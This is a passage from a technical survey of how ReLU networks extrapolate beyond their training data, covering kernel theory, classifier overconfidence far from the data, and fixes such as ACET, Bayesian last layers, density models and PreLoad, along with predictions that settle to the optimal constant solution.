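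The kernel calculations show that training also matters. A network can represent a linear target, which has no vertices for the training data to leave out, but the kernel solution is still wrong in the negative quadrant if all the data are in the positive one. Similarly, if a very wide network with biases learns |x| from examples at −1, 0 and 1, its final slope on the right is 0.80 instead of 1. The L1 norm is also piecewise affine, and its vertices pass through the training region, but ordinary networks extrapolated it only with suitable settings.

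Strict observability is impossible without further assumptions. The functions |x| and |x| + ReLU(x − 50) agree on every training set below 50, and a ReLU network can represent both. Training has to favour the first function, as a penalty on changes of slope does. The conditions of Rocha and colleagues can therefore rule out targets, but meeting them does not guarantee correct extrapolation.

### Why the origin is special

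Shifting the training data and the test input by the same amount can change the prediction of a very wide network, because the kernel depends on lengths and angles measured from the origin. Rotating all the inputs about the origin leaves these unchanged. The initial biases are centred on zero, so the breakpoints are densest near the origin wherever the data are. They are therefore denser around a test input at the origin with all the data far away than around a test input far from data near the origin.

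Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studies the second situation by moving the whole training set a distance t in one direction and examining the prediction near the origin as t grows. Kim's theorem states that the prediction becomes quadratic there. This is compatible with Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues, which concerns inputs far from the origin.

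In one dimension, a single training example is enough to check the result. Let the target be g(x) = x and place the example at x = −t, where its value is −t. As t grows, the prediction at a fixed x tends to

f(x) = −(1 − πx + 2x arctan x)/2π.

Near the origin this is approximately −0.16 + 0.5x − 0.32x², so the function does have a quadratic term. But the full function also has a fourth-order term, because 2x arctan x = 2x² − (2/3)x⁴ + …. At x = 3, the quadratic approximation gives −1.52 and the full formula gives 0.15. Kim's proof leaves out how the Gaussian density of the weights varies with the bias, which is why the higher derivatives vanish in his theorem. His result is therefore best read as a leading-order approximation close to the origin.

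The prediction curves near zero because many units switch there. The density of switching points is nearly constant close to zero, so the slope changes at a nearly constant rate. Farther out, the density falls and the curve straightens. This can happen with unstandardised data whose values all lie far to one side of zero.

### Beyond the fixed kernel

A real network has finite width, often has more than one hidden layer, and can change its features during training. Different results allow for one or two of these properties at a time.

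#### Depth and finite width

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, extend part of the theory to fully connected networks of any depth, still assuming infinite width. For ReLU and related activations, they prove that at least one finite training set, though not necessarily every one, makes the network's average output grow without limit. The proof uses the deep kernel's growth for large inputs, which is proportional to a fixed power of the input's length. For ReLU that power is 1, which corresponds to linear growth. The theorem does not establish how soon the slope settles or whether it is correct.

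Ziomek and colleagues also trained finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sinusoidal, a linear and a quadratic target. In five runs per target, the standard ReLU networks extrapolated linearly, typically by continuing the trend at the edge of the data. These results and those of Xu and colleagues for four-layer networks are good evidence that early linearity also occurs in finite networks with more than one hidden layer. But the tests used simple targets with few inputs, so they are weaker evidence about networks for images or text.

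#### Changing features

The larger gap in the fixed-kernel theory is feature learning, which it leaves out by design, as *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) points out. That paper's theory uses the trained network's gradients instead and, unlike a fixed kernel, can account for a fall in their effective dimension during training.

This difference can change the line the network follows. For the examples (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the kernel solution with biases has a final slope of 0.595, while the minimum-norm interpolant is the line y = x, because any bend would add to its penalty. Both fit the data exactly and are linear far out, but only the minimum-norm interpolant continues the linear target correctly.

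*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* follows the kernel as it changes, expressing the trained function as a sum of kernel contributions accumulated over training. In one experiment, a network learned to classify the handwritten digits 0 to 4. After training, the tangent features of these digits formed separate clusters, but those of the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. This resembles the problem of missing directions, except that the relevant directions are in the space of tangent features and can change as the network learns. The experiment does not show how far from the training data predictions become linear, or with what slope.

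#### A proof with both layers trained

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, prove that a finite network can recover a linear target without the kernel assumption. Their network has two hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ ReLU(w₂·x).

The inputs are Gaussian and the target is a·x. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and trains both layers. If the number of examples is at least a constant multiple of the number of inputs, then with high probability v₁w₁ converges to a and v₂w₂ to −a. The network then computes

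ReLU(a·x) − ReLU(−a·x) = a·x,

which is correct at any distance and in every direction.

The proof divides training into three phases. The incoming weights first turn towards a and −a, then the weights in both layers grow, and finally the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Training is not in the kernel regime, because the incoming weights change direction completely.

Training can also stall. Tinaz and colleagues show that the loss, averaged over unlimited data, has infinitely many other stationary points. At each of them, both hidden units point in the same direction, and the network computes either ReLU(a·x) or −ReLU(−a·x). Its output is correct in half of all directions and zero in the other half, however much data it was trained on.

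The theorem assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs, which avoids these points. In experiments with random signs, two-unit networks got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. Networks with more hidden units usually reached a correct solution, but the proof does not yet cover them.

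## Why classifiers grow confident far from the data and how this is prevented

A ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of one class when an input moves far enough from the origin in nearly any direction, whether or not there are training data there. The network's outputs eventually become linear along each ray, so the differences between them usually grow steadily, and the softmax function turns these growing differences into a probability close to one. Ordinary training does not remove this effect, but several changes to how the classifier computes its probabilities do.

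### From outputs to confidence

For K classes, the last layer of a classifier gives K numbers f₁, …, f_K, called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = e^{f_k} / (e^{f₁} + … + e^{f_K}).

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It is always less than 1 and at least 1/K, the value it takes when the classifier has no preference. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes and a gap g, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^{−g}).

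Suppose the gap grows as 0.5t along a ray. The confidence is then 50% at t = 0, 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20.

### The theorem and its proof

By the ray lemma, the logits at tx are affine in t once t is large enough. Let f(x) = Vx + a be the affine map in the final region, where row v_k of V belongs to class k. Hein and colleagues prove that if no region's matrix has two identical rows, then the confidence at tx tends to 1 as t grows, for all x outside a set of zero volume.

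For the proof, let k be the class whose logit has the largest slope, v_k·x. Its gap to any other class j is

f_k(tx) − f_j(tx) = t(v_k − v_j)·x + a_k − a_j.

If no other class has the same slope, every gap grows in proportion to t. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^{f_k} gives

p_k(tx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^{−(f_k(tx) − f_j(tx))}),

and every term in the sum tends to zero. Two classes have equal slopes only if (v_k − v_j)·x = 0. Because the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so there are finitely many such hyperplanes, and together they have zero volume.

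The proof does not involve the training data, so high confidence far away is not evidence that the predicted class is correct. The theorem also does not specify how far out confidence becomes high. If the gap to the only other class is st, the confidence passes 99% at t = 4.6/s, which is very far out when s is small because the ray runs close to the decision boundary. For a single affine map on the plane with two classes, the inputs with less than 99% confidence form a strip of constant width around the decision boundary. The share of a circle of radius r that lies in this strip falls like 1/r, so confidence is high on almost all of a large circle.

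Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. Hein and colleagues point out that this cannot prevent high confidence far from the data. In the example, dividing by 10 only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.3% from t = 10 to t = 100.

#### When two classes tie

If two classes tie for the largest slope along a ray, the gap between them settles at the constant a_k − a_j. The confidence then tends to a value below 1, and to 50% if the two constants are equal. When all the rows differ, such ties occur only in exceptional directions.

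Two identical rows can produce a tie throughout a cone. For example, suppose one logit is the tent function with breakpoints at 0, 1 and 2, and the other is always 0. Both rows are zero in the outer regions, so the confidence is 50% at every input below 0 or above 2. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. Such rows can occur when every unit in the last hidden layer is off throughout a cone. Requiring that no two rows be identical is stricter than necessary, since the result still holds if a third class has a larger slope.

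#### A classifier without this problem

Softmax alone does not cause the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of the terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), with one term for each training example x_l. Far from every training example, all these terms approach zero, so the logits do too, and the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes.

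For this type of network, they also give an explicit distance. Let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. All probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest example is at least

(1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.2 is enough.

### Do bounded pixel values prevent overconfidence?

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the origin, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images. To measure how far from the origin an input has to be in practice, they multiplied uniform random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 photographs, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1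 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

They then projected the scaled noise back into the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still had confidence above 95%, although they are no longer far away in norm. At the median factor for SVHN, about 96% of the pixel values become exactly 1, so the image is almost white. Bounded pixel values rule out the limit in the theorem, but classifiers can still be highly confident on meaningless images.

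The theorem does not explain high confidence inside the valid range, because the network may not have reached its final affine map there. Confidence also varies within this range. The MNIST network's average confidence was 99.1% on the MNIST test images, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on smoothed noise.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues propose adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which lowers the confidence on noise without changing the architecture. To the usual training loss it adds

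λ E[ max_{‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ 0.3} log confidence(u) ],

where Z is a random noise image. The maximum is over all images u whose pixel values differ from those of Z by at most 0.3. At each training step, the method searches for the most confident image in this neighbourhood and adjusts the network to lower its confidence. A simpler version, CEDA, lowers the confidence only at Z itself.

The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The altered noise comes from searching within 0.3 of a noise image for inputs that produce high confidence, using five times as many steps as in training.

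| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Altered noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA lowers confidence on noise like that used in training but not on nearby altered noise, while ACET lowers it on both. Neither lowers it on CIFAR-100 photographs or photographs of classrooms, which resemble the training images more closely than noise does. ACET hardly changed accuracy compared with ordinary training. The test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%, and on MNIST it rose from 0.51% to 0.66%.

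ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST and from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The method can therefore move overconfidence farther from the data, but it doesn't prevent it. It also requires more computation, because each training step includes a 40-step search.

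### Why other measures of uncertainty level off

Confidence is only one measure of a classifier's uncertainty. Other measures compare several networks, such as an ensemble of separately trained ones, or copies of one network with different units randomly switched off. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà study four measures:

- the highest class probability, which is the confidence;
- the class variance, which is the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes;
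- the entropy of the average prediction, which is largest when all classes are equally likely;
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and measures how much the networks disagree.

When one input variable grows while the others stay fixed, all four measures provably converge to constant values, because each network eventually follows one affine map and its probabilities stop changing. The measures therefore cannot distinguish a distant input from one ten times as far away.

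The fixed value can still indicate high uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes and five networks, each of which becomes certain of one class far from the data. If all five choose the same class, the highest average probability is 1 and the other three measures are 0, which indicates complete certainty. If three choose one class and two choose the other, the highest average probability is 0.6, the class variance is 0.24, and the entropy and mutual information are both 0.67. The result shows that the measures stop responding to distance, but they can still detect a distant input if the networks disagree enough there.

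Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Single networks, ordinary ensembles and networks with units switched off at random all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

The theorem assumes that the matrix of each network's final region has no zero entries. The probabilities converge along the path even without this assumption, because the gap between any two logits eventually stays constant or grows without limit. The assumption does not guarantee the paper's stronger claim that the probabilities stop responding to small changes in any input variable. For example, a ReLU network can compute the logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ for positive inputs. The probability of the second class is then 1/(1 + e^{−x₂}), which depends on x₂ however large x₁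 becomes. The stronger claim holds if one class's logit has a larger slope along the path than all the others.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

When networks disagree, averaging their predictions can keep the confidence below one. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the single set of trained weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights and averages the resulting predictions. Its theorems cover two-class classifiers, which need only one logit, the difference between the two classes' scores.

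In the simplest version, only the last layer's weights are uncertain. The logit is w·φ(x), where φ(x) contains the outputs of the last hidden layer and w has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit then has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}), the average probability is approximately σ(z), where

z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far out along a ray, φ usually grows in proportion to t. The mean of the logit then grows like t. Its variance grows like t², because the same uncertainty in a weight has a larger effect when it multiplies a larger feature. The square root in the denominator therefore also grows like t, so z approaches a constant.

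The limit of the confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction in which the weights are least uncertain. This follows because μ·φ is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and φᵀΣφ is at least λ‖φ‖². Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound when all the layers have uncertain weights.

In the example with a gap of 0.5t, suppose the slope has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The formula then gives a limiting confidence of 83% instead of 100%. The exact limit is 84%, the probability that the slope is positive. Far from the data, almost every setting of the weights gives near-certainty, but 16% of them predict the other class. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost all settings predict the same class, and the formula gives a limit of 99.97%. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the weights are uncertain enough.

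#### Tests and costs

Kristiadi and colleagues obtain the Gaussian from a Laplace approximation, which uses the trained weights as the mean and the curvature of the training loss to set the covariance. The method therefore works on a network that is already trained. With two classes, using z does not change the predicted class, because z has the same sign as the original logit.

They tested the last-layer version on pairs of classes that are hard to distinguish, using uniform noise multiplied by 100. For two CIFAR-10 classes, the average confidence on this noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, but the confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. For two MNIST digits, the confidence fell from 100% to 67.5% on the noise and from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary test images.

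With more than two classes, the results were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer version lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but confidence for MNIST stayed at 99.9%. An approximation that covers all layers and includes some correlations between weights lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but it took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

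These methods also lower confidence on inputs closer to the training data. The last-layer version lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on images of house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, while its confidence on CIFAR-10 test images fell only from 97.1% to 92.8%.

### Making the variance grow faster

The variance of the logits has to grow faster than t² to bring the confidence down to 1/K. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding a random function made of infinitely many ReLU features.

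With a single input, the features have breakpoints spread evenly along the line, and each has a small independent random weight. At x > 0, a feature with its breakpoint at c contributes (x − c)² times the variance of its weight if c is between 0 and x, and nothing if c is larger. If the weights have total variance v per unit length, the variance of the sum is

v ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = vx³/3.

The variance grows faster than quadratically because there are infinitely many features, and new ones keep activating as the input moves outwards. With finitely many, growth would be only quadratic beyond the last breakpoint. Features that face the other way cover negative inputs. When the input has several coordinates, the method averages the variances from the individual coordinates.

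The added function has mean zero, so the mean of each logit does not change. But the standard deviation of the logits now grows like t^{3/2} and eventually exceeds their mean, which grows like t. The added noise is independent and equally large for every class, so far from the data each class is equally likely to have the largest logit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K, using approximations similar to those in their earlier work.

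The table continues the example with a gap of 0.5t. The second column uses a slope with standard deviation 0.5, and the third adds a cubic variance with v = 0.01.

| t | Fixed weights | Gaussian weights | With infinite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 83.1% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 83.1% | 60.4% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 83.1% | 53.4% |

Confidence falls slowly here because z decreases only as 1/√t. A larger v makes it fall faster but adds more uncertainty near the data. The added variance is zero at the origin, so the method requires centred and scaled inputs. In its basic form, the method has little effect close to the data.

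Kristiadi and colleagues also added the random functions to the network's hidden layers, because a foreign image may be farther from the training data there than in pixel space. They set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of ordinary test images and measured the share of foreign images it also accepted. Compared with using the last-layer Gaussian alone, adding the random functions reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST, from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100.

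The method needs no retraining and adds little computation to each prediction. But its best results required tuning the added variance with noise images, which made the probabilities slightly less accurate on ordinary test images. A single variance setting per layer cannot add much uncertainty to foreign images without also adding some to training images that resemble them.

### Combining the classifier with a density model

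The confidence can also depend directly on whether the input resembles the training data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, train a classifier together with two density models. One density, p_in, describes the training data, and the other, p_out, describes a broad collection of unrelated images. If the two sources are equally likely, the probability of class k is

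[q_k(x) p_in(x) + p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)],

where q_k is the classifier's usual softmax probability. Where p_in is much larger than p_out, this is close to q_k. Where p_out is much larger, it is close to 1/K. The predicted class never changes, because the formula preserves the order of the probabilities.

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in p_out wider than every Gaussian in p_in. A wider Gaussian has a heavier tail, so the ratio r = p_in/p_out tends to zero far from the data. The confidence is at most (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, however confident the ReLU classifier itself is. Meinke and Hein use this bound to derive an explicit distance from the nearest training example beyond which the confidence is close to 1/K.

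Suppose there are two classes and a one-dimensional input, and both densities are single Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out. Then r = 2e^{−0.375x²}. Even if the classifier is certain, the combined confidence is only 53% at x = 3 and 50.2% at x = 4.

The method also gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around a chosen input. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images per dataset and computed the largest ball around each in which their method guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/K. They then searched these balls for images on which other methods were more confident than on a typical test image. They always found one for ordinary classifiers and for outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give equal probabilities on unrelated images. For ACET, they found one for at most 3.5% of the noise images.

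#### Performance near the data

To compare performance on less extreme inputs, Meinke and Hein measured how often a classifier is more confident on a random test image than on a random foreign image. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this was 87.3% for the ordinary classifier, 94.2% for their method and 95.3% for outlier exposure. Outlier exposure has no density model, so the improvement near the data probably comes mainly from training on unrelated images, though the guarantee comes from the density model.

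The method needs a large collection of unrelated images as well as the two density models. It had little effect on accuracy for most datasets, but test error on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.3% with the ordinary classifier to 25.9%.

### Measuring density in feature space

Some methods estimate the density of the training data in a hidden layer instead of the input space. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to predict how switching off or otherwise altering a gene changes a cell's activity. This is a regression task, but the rule for combining a prediction with a default also works for class probabilities.

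An encoder network converts the input into features z. A normalizing flow, which is a flexible density model, then estimates how common such features are in the training data. The method converts this density into a number n, called the evidence, which acts like a number of observations. The final prediction combines the network's prediction χ with a default prediction χ₀ that has evidence n₀:

(n₀χ₀ + nχ) / (n₀ + n).

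As n approaches zero, the result approaches the default. For example, if a two-class classifier has a default probability of 0.5 with n₀ = 1, and the network's probability is 0.99, the result is 0.985 when n = 100 and 0.505 when n = 0.01. In PRESCRIBE, the default is the activity of an unaltered cell.

Cheng and colleagues state that this design drives the evidence towards zero far from the training data. For a ReLU encoder, this happens along a ray if the features have a nonzero slope far out and the estimated density has a bounded gradient. The features then move along a straight line without limit, and a density with a bounded gradient must vanish at infinity, since otherwise its total probability would be infinite. If the slope far out is zero, the features stop moving and the evidence settles at a fixed value, which may be high.

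These conditions do not ensure low evidence at a moderate distance from the training data. An encoder can give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one, and no density model applied to those features can distinguish them. Meinke and Hein avoided normalizing flows because flows can assign high density to data unlike their training data and offer no direct way to control the density far away.

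Cheng and colleagues tested PRESCRIBE on genes missing from the training data, not on inputs that move towards infinity. They improved accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods by discarding predictions with low confidence scores. The score also includes the expected variability of the cells' response, so this improvement does not measure the effect of the evidence alone.

### Adding a class whose logit grows quadratically

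Another approach is to change the output layer. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for foreign inputs. If G₁, …, G_m are the outputs of the last hidden layer, the extra class has the logit

w₁G₁(x)² + … + w_mG_m(x)² + b,

with every weight w_i positive. The ordinary logits are affine in the same features, so they grow at most linearly along a ray, while the extra logit grows quadratically if at least one feature keeps growing. Rashid and colleagues call the method PreLoad.

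They prove that the probability of an ordinary class cannot tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction, provided the rows of the final affine map satisfy a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues.

The theorems do not give the distance at which this happens. Suppose the ordinary logits are 0.5t and 0, and the extra logit is 0.01t² − 5. The first class has a probability of 99.3% at both t = 10 and t = 50. The extra class overtakes it only at about t = 58.5, but by t = 100 its probability is almost 1.

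#### Detection near and far

Rashid and colleagues compared PreLoad with an extra class with an ordinary linear logit, with outlier exposure, and with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to an ordinary classifier's features. The table gives the percentage of foreign inputs each method accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary test images. The far-away inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000. The other columns average over six collections of foreign images and noise with valid pixel values.

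| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100.0 | 51.1 | 77.2 | 10.9 |
| Feature density | 0.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 | 47.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 60.2 | 5.5 |
| Linear extra class | 20.0 | 5.7 | 27.5 | 3.3 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 | 6.6 |

A method can detect inputs far from the data well and still miss inputs near it. The feature density detected all the far-away noise but missed many realistic images from outside the training distribution, and on MNIST it did worse than the ordinary classifier. Outlier exposure was instead weaker on far-away noise.

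The two kinds of extra class did about equally well on realistic images, so the squared features probably contribute little there. They help far from the training data, where results with the linear extra class varied widely between training runs. PreLoad accepted none of the far-away noise for any of the five datasets that Rashid and colleagues tested.

PreLoad requires unrelated images for training the extra class, but no density model or distribution over weights. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 of these images, either throughout 100 epochs of training or for 10 epochs of fine-tuning after ordinary training. With fine-tuning, PreLoad still rejected all the far-away noise, but for CIFAR-10 it accepted 12.0% of the realistic foreign images, compared with 6.0% when the unrelated images were used throughout training.

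## When outputs settle to a constant instead of growing

A ReLU network's outputs usually grow along a ray, but on many realistic unfamiliar inputs they move towards a fixed value instead. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as test inputs became less like the training data, the predictions of image and text networks tended towards the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would have been best if the network had ignored its input. The same network can show both behaviours, because its output depends on both the direction and the distance of an input from the training data.

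### The optimal constant solution

For training labels y₁, …, y_N and a loss ℓ, the optimal constant solution is the output c that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ).

The constant depends on the labels and the loss, but not on the inputs or the architecture. Suppose nine of the ten patients in a training set are healthy (label 0) and one is ill (label 1).

| Loss | Optimal constant solution | For the ten patients |
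|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | each class's share of the labels | 90% healthy, 10% ill |
| Squared error | mean label | 0.1 |
| Gaussian likelihood | mean and standard deviation of the labels | 0.1 and 0.3 |

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If illness is the correct class for 10% of examples and the network always gives it probability p, the average loss is −0.9 ln(1 − p) − 0.1 ln p. This is smallest at p = 0.1, where the loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5.

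With the Gaussian loss, the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ to minimize ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². The best constant μ is the mean label. If V is the average squared deviation from that mean, the average loss is ln σ² + V/σ², which is smallest when σ² = V. Here V is 0.09, so σ = √V = 0.3. Kang and colleagues' formula for σ omits the square root.

The optimal constant solution can be a confident prediction. If 90% of the training patients are healthy, a classifier that falls back to this solution assigns every unfamiliar patient a 90% probability of being healthy. The solution assigns the neutral probability of 1/K to each of the K classes only if the classes are equally common in the training data.

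### Tests on shifted data

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution. These included sketches of ImageNet objects, skin lesions photographed in other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by other customers. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The researchers trained with all three losses and repeated each run five times.

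To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label on test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For images, they used a linear classifier on features from a separate, pretrained network.

They then compared this score with the average distance between the predictions and the optimal constant solution. The distance generally fell as the score rose, for all three losses and for both images and text. In the regression networks, the predicted standard deviation increased with the shift, so the outputs were not all simply shrinking towards zero.

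The score measures how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart, which does not always match how hard the new inputs are for the network. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set containing only one kind of training image would score high, although the network should handle it well. The score also cannot exceed 1, so it cannot distinguish an easily recognised shift from one ten times as large. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens far out along a ray.

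The evidence from text is weaker than that from images. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the Amazon reviews by other customers that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would probably bring predictions closer to the constant even without a shift.

Outputs can also move towards the constant but stop far short of it. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, and its confidence still averaged 80%, although the optimal constant solution for its ten equally common classes is 10% each.

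### How features shrink from layer to layer

Let φ be the features that enter a layer, W the layer's weight matrix and b its biases. The matrix stretches features by different amounts in different directions. In trained networks, a few directions often have much larger stretching factors than the rest, and the matrix is then approximately low-rank. Kang and colleagues explain the move towards a constant in four steps:

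1. The features of training inputs lie mostly along the strongly stretched directions.
2. The features of shifted inputs lie less along these directions, so Wφ is shorter.
3. The loss accumulates over layers. If each of five layers passes on only 70% as much signal for a shifted input as for a training input, 17% is left at the end.
4. Once Wφ is small compared with b, the output is close to what the remaining layers compute from the biases alone.

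They measured each part of this explanation on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the average squared length of Wφ and the share of φ along the strongest directions both fell as the rotation or noise increased. When they set Wφ to zero near the end of the network, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. An ImageNet network showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

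Rotating the digits moves their pixel values but hardly changes them, so the input's norm stays almost the same. The features shrink because the input has changed direction.

#### Two exceptions

Adversarial inputs are one of the exceptions implied by the title of an earlier workshop version, *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits slightly, in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. The predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution, and in every layer the features were larger than those of ordinary digits.

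The other exception is a network that predicts a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts individual pixels, moved them away from it and made the features larger. The predicted ages rose with the noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

In both exceptions, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant, which supports the proposed mechanism. The exceptions also show that a shift can strengthen the signals a network responds to.

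### Why the biases give this particular constant

Shrinking features explain why outputs approach a constant, but not why it should be the optimal one. Write the output as w·φ + b, where φ now contains the features of the last hidden layer. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to b is zero only when the average prediction equals the average label ȳ. This gives

b = ȳ − w·φ̄,

where φ̄ is the average feature vector over the training set. The bias therefore equals the optimal constant solution only if the features contribute nothing on average.

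Training does not guarantee that the constant equals the mean training label. The network f(x) = ReLU(x), which has an output bias of 0, fits the training examples (0, 0) and (1, 1) exactly. It returns 0 for every negative input, although the mean label is 0.5.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why the two values are often close. A bias acts like an input that has the same value for every example, so every example contributes to its updates. The paper proves that deep linear networks (networks without ReLU) with biases learn the optimal constant solution first if the data are symmetric enough. It also reports the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

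Convolutional networks without biases also went through this phase, because the training images resemble one another. When Rubruck and colleagues placed the digit classes in separate parts of a larger image, the phase disappeared. In a linear network without biases, the early output for an input x is proportional to ȳ(x̄·x), where x̄ is the average training input. A shifted input whose dot product with x̄ is small would then give an output near zero instead of ȳ.

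This theory explains how the constant enters the network early in training, but not why the biases should still encode it at the end. For a two-class network with a single output bias and exponential loss, Kang and colleagues prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples with the smallest margin, which are those the network classifies correctly by the least amount. If these examples have the same class balance as the whole training set, the bias points towards the more common class, as the optimal constant solution does. But if they are one healthy and one ill patient, the bias is 0, whereas the best constant for the ten patients under this loss is ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1 in favour of healthy.

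### A theorem about deep networks without biases

Kang and colleagues also analyse deep two-class ReLU networks with no biases. These networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every input has a length of at most 1.
- Gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps, and the training loss falls to zero.
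- The weights converge in direction to those with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example an output of the correct sign and a size of at least 1.
- The network is deeper and wider than some other network that already fits the data in this way.

The third assumption is strong, because earlier theory guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of this minimisation problem, which may not be the global minimum.

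For training inputs, a separate result shows that features in every layer have a substantial average length if there are enough examples. For shifted inputs, the theorem says that each of the L layers has one special direction. If the features' average component along that direction is at most ε in any one layer, the average size of the output is at most about

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)).

Here C₀ limits the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, and C₂ is another constant.

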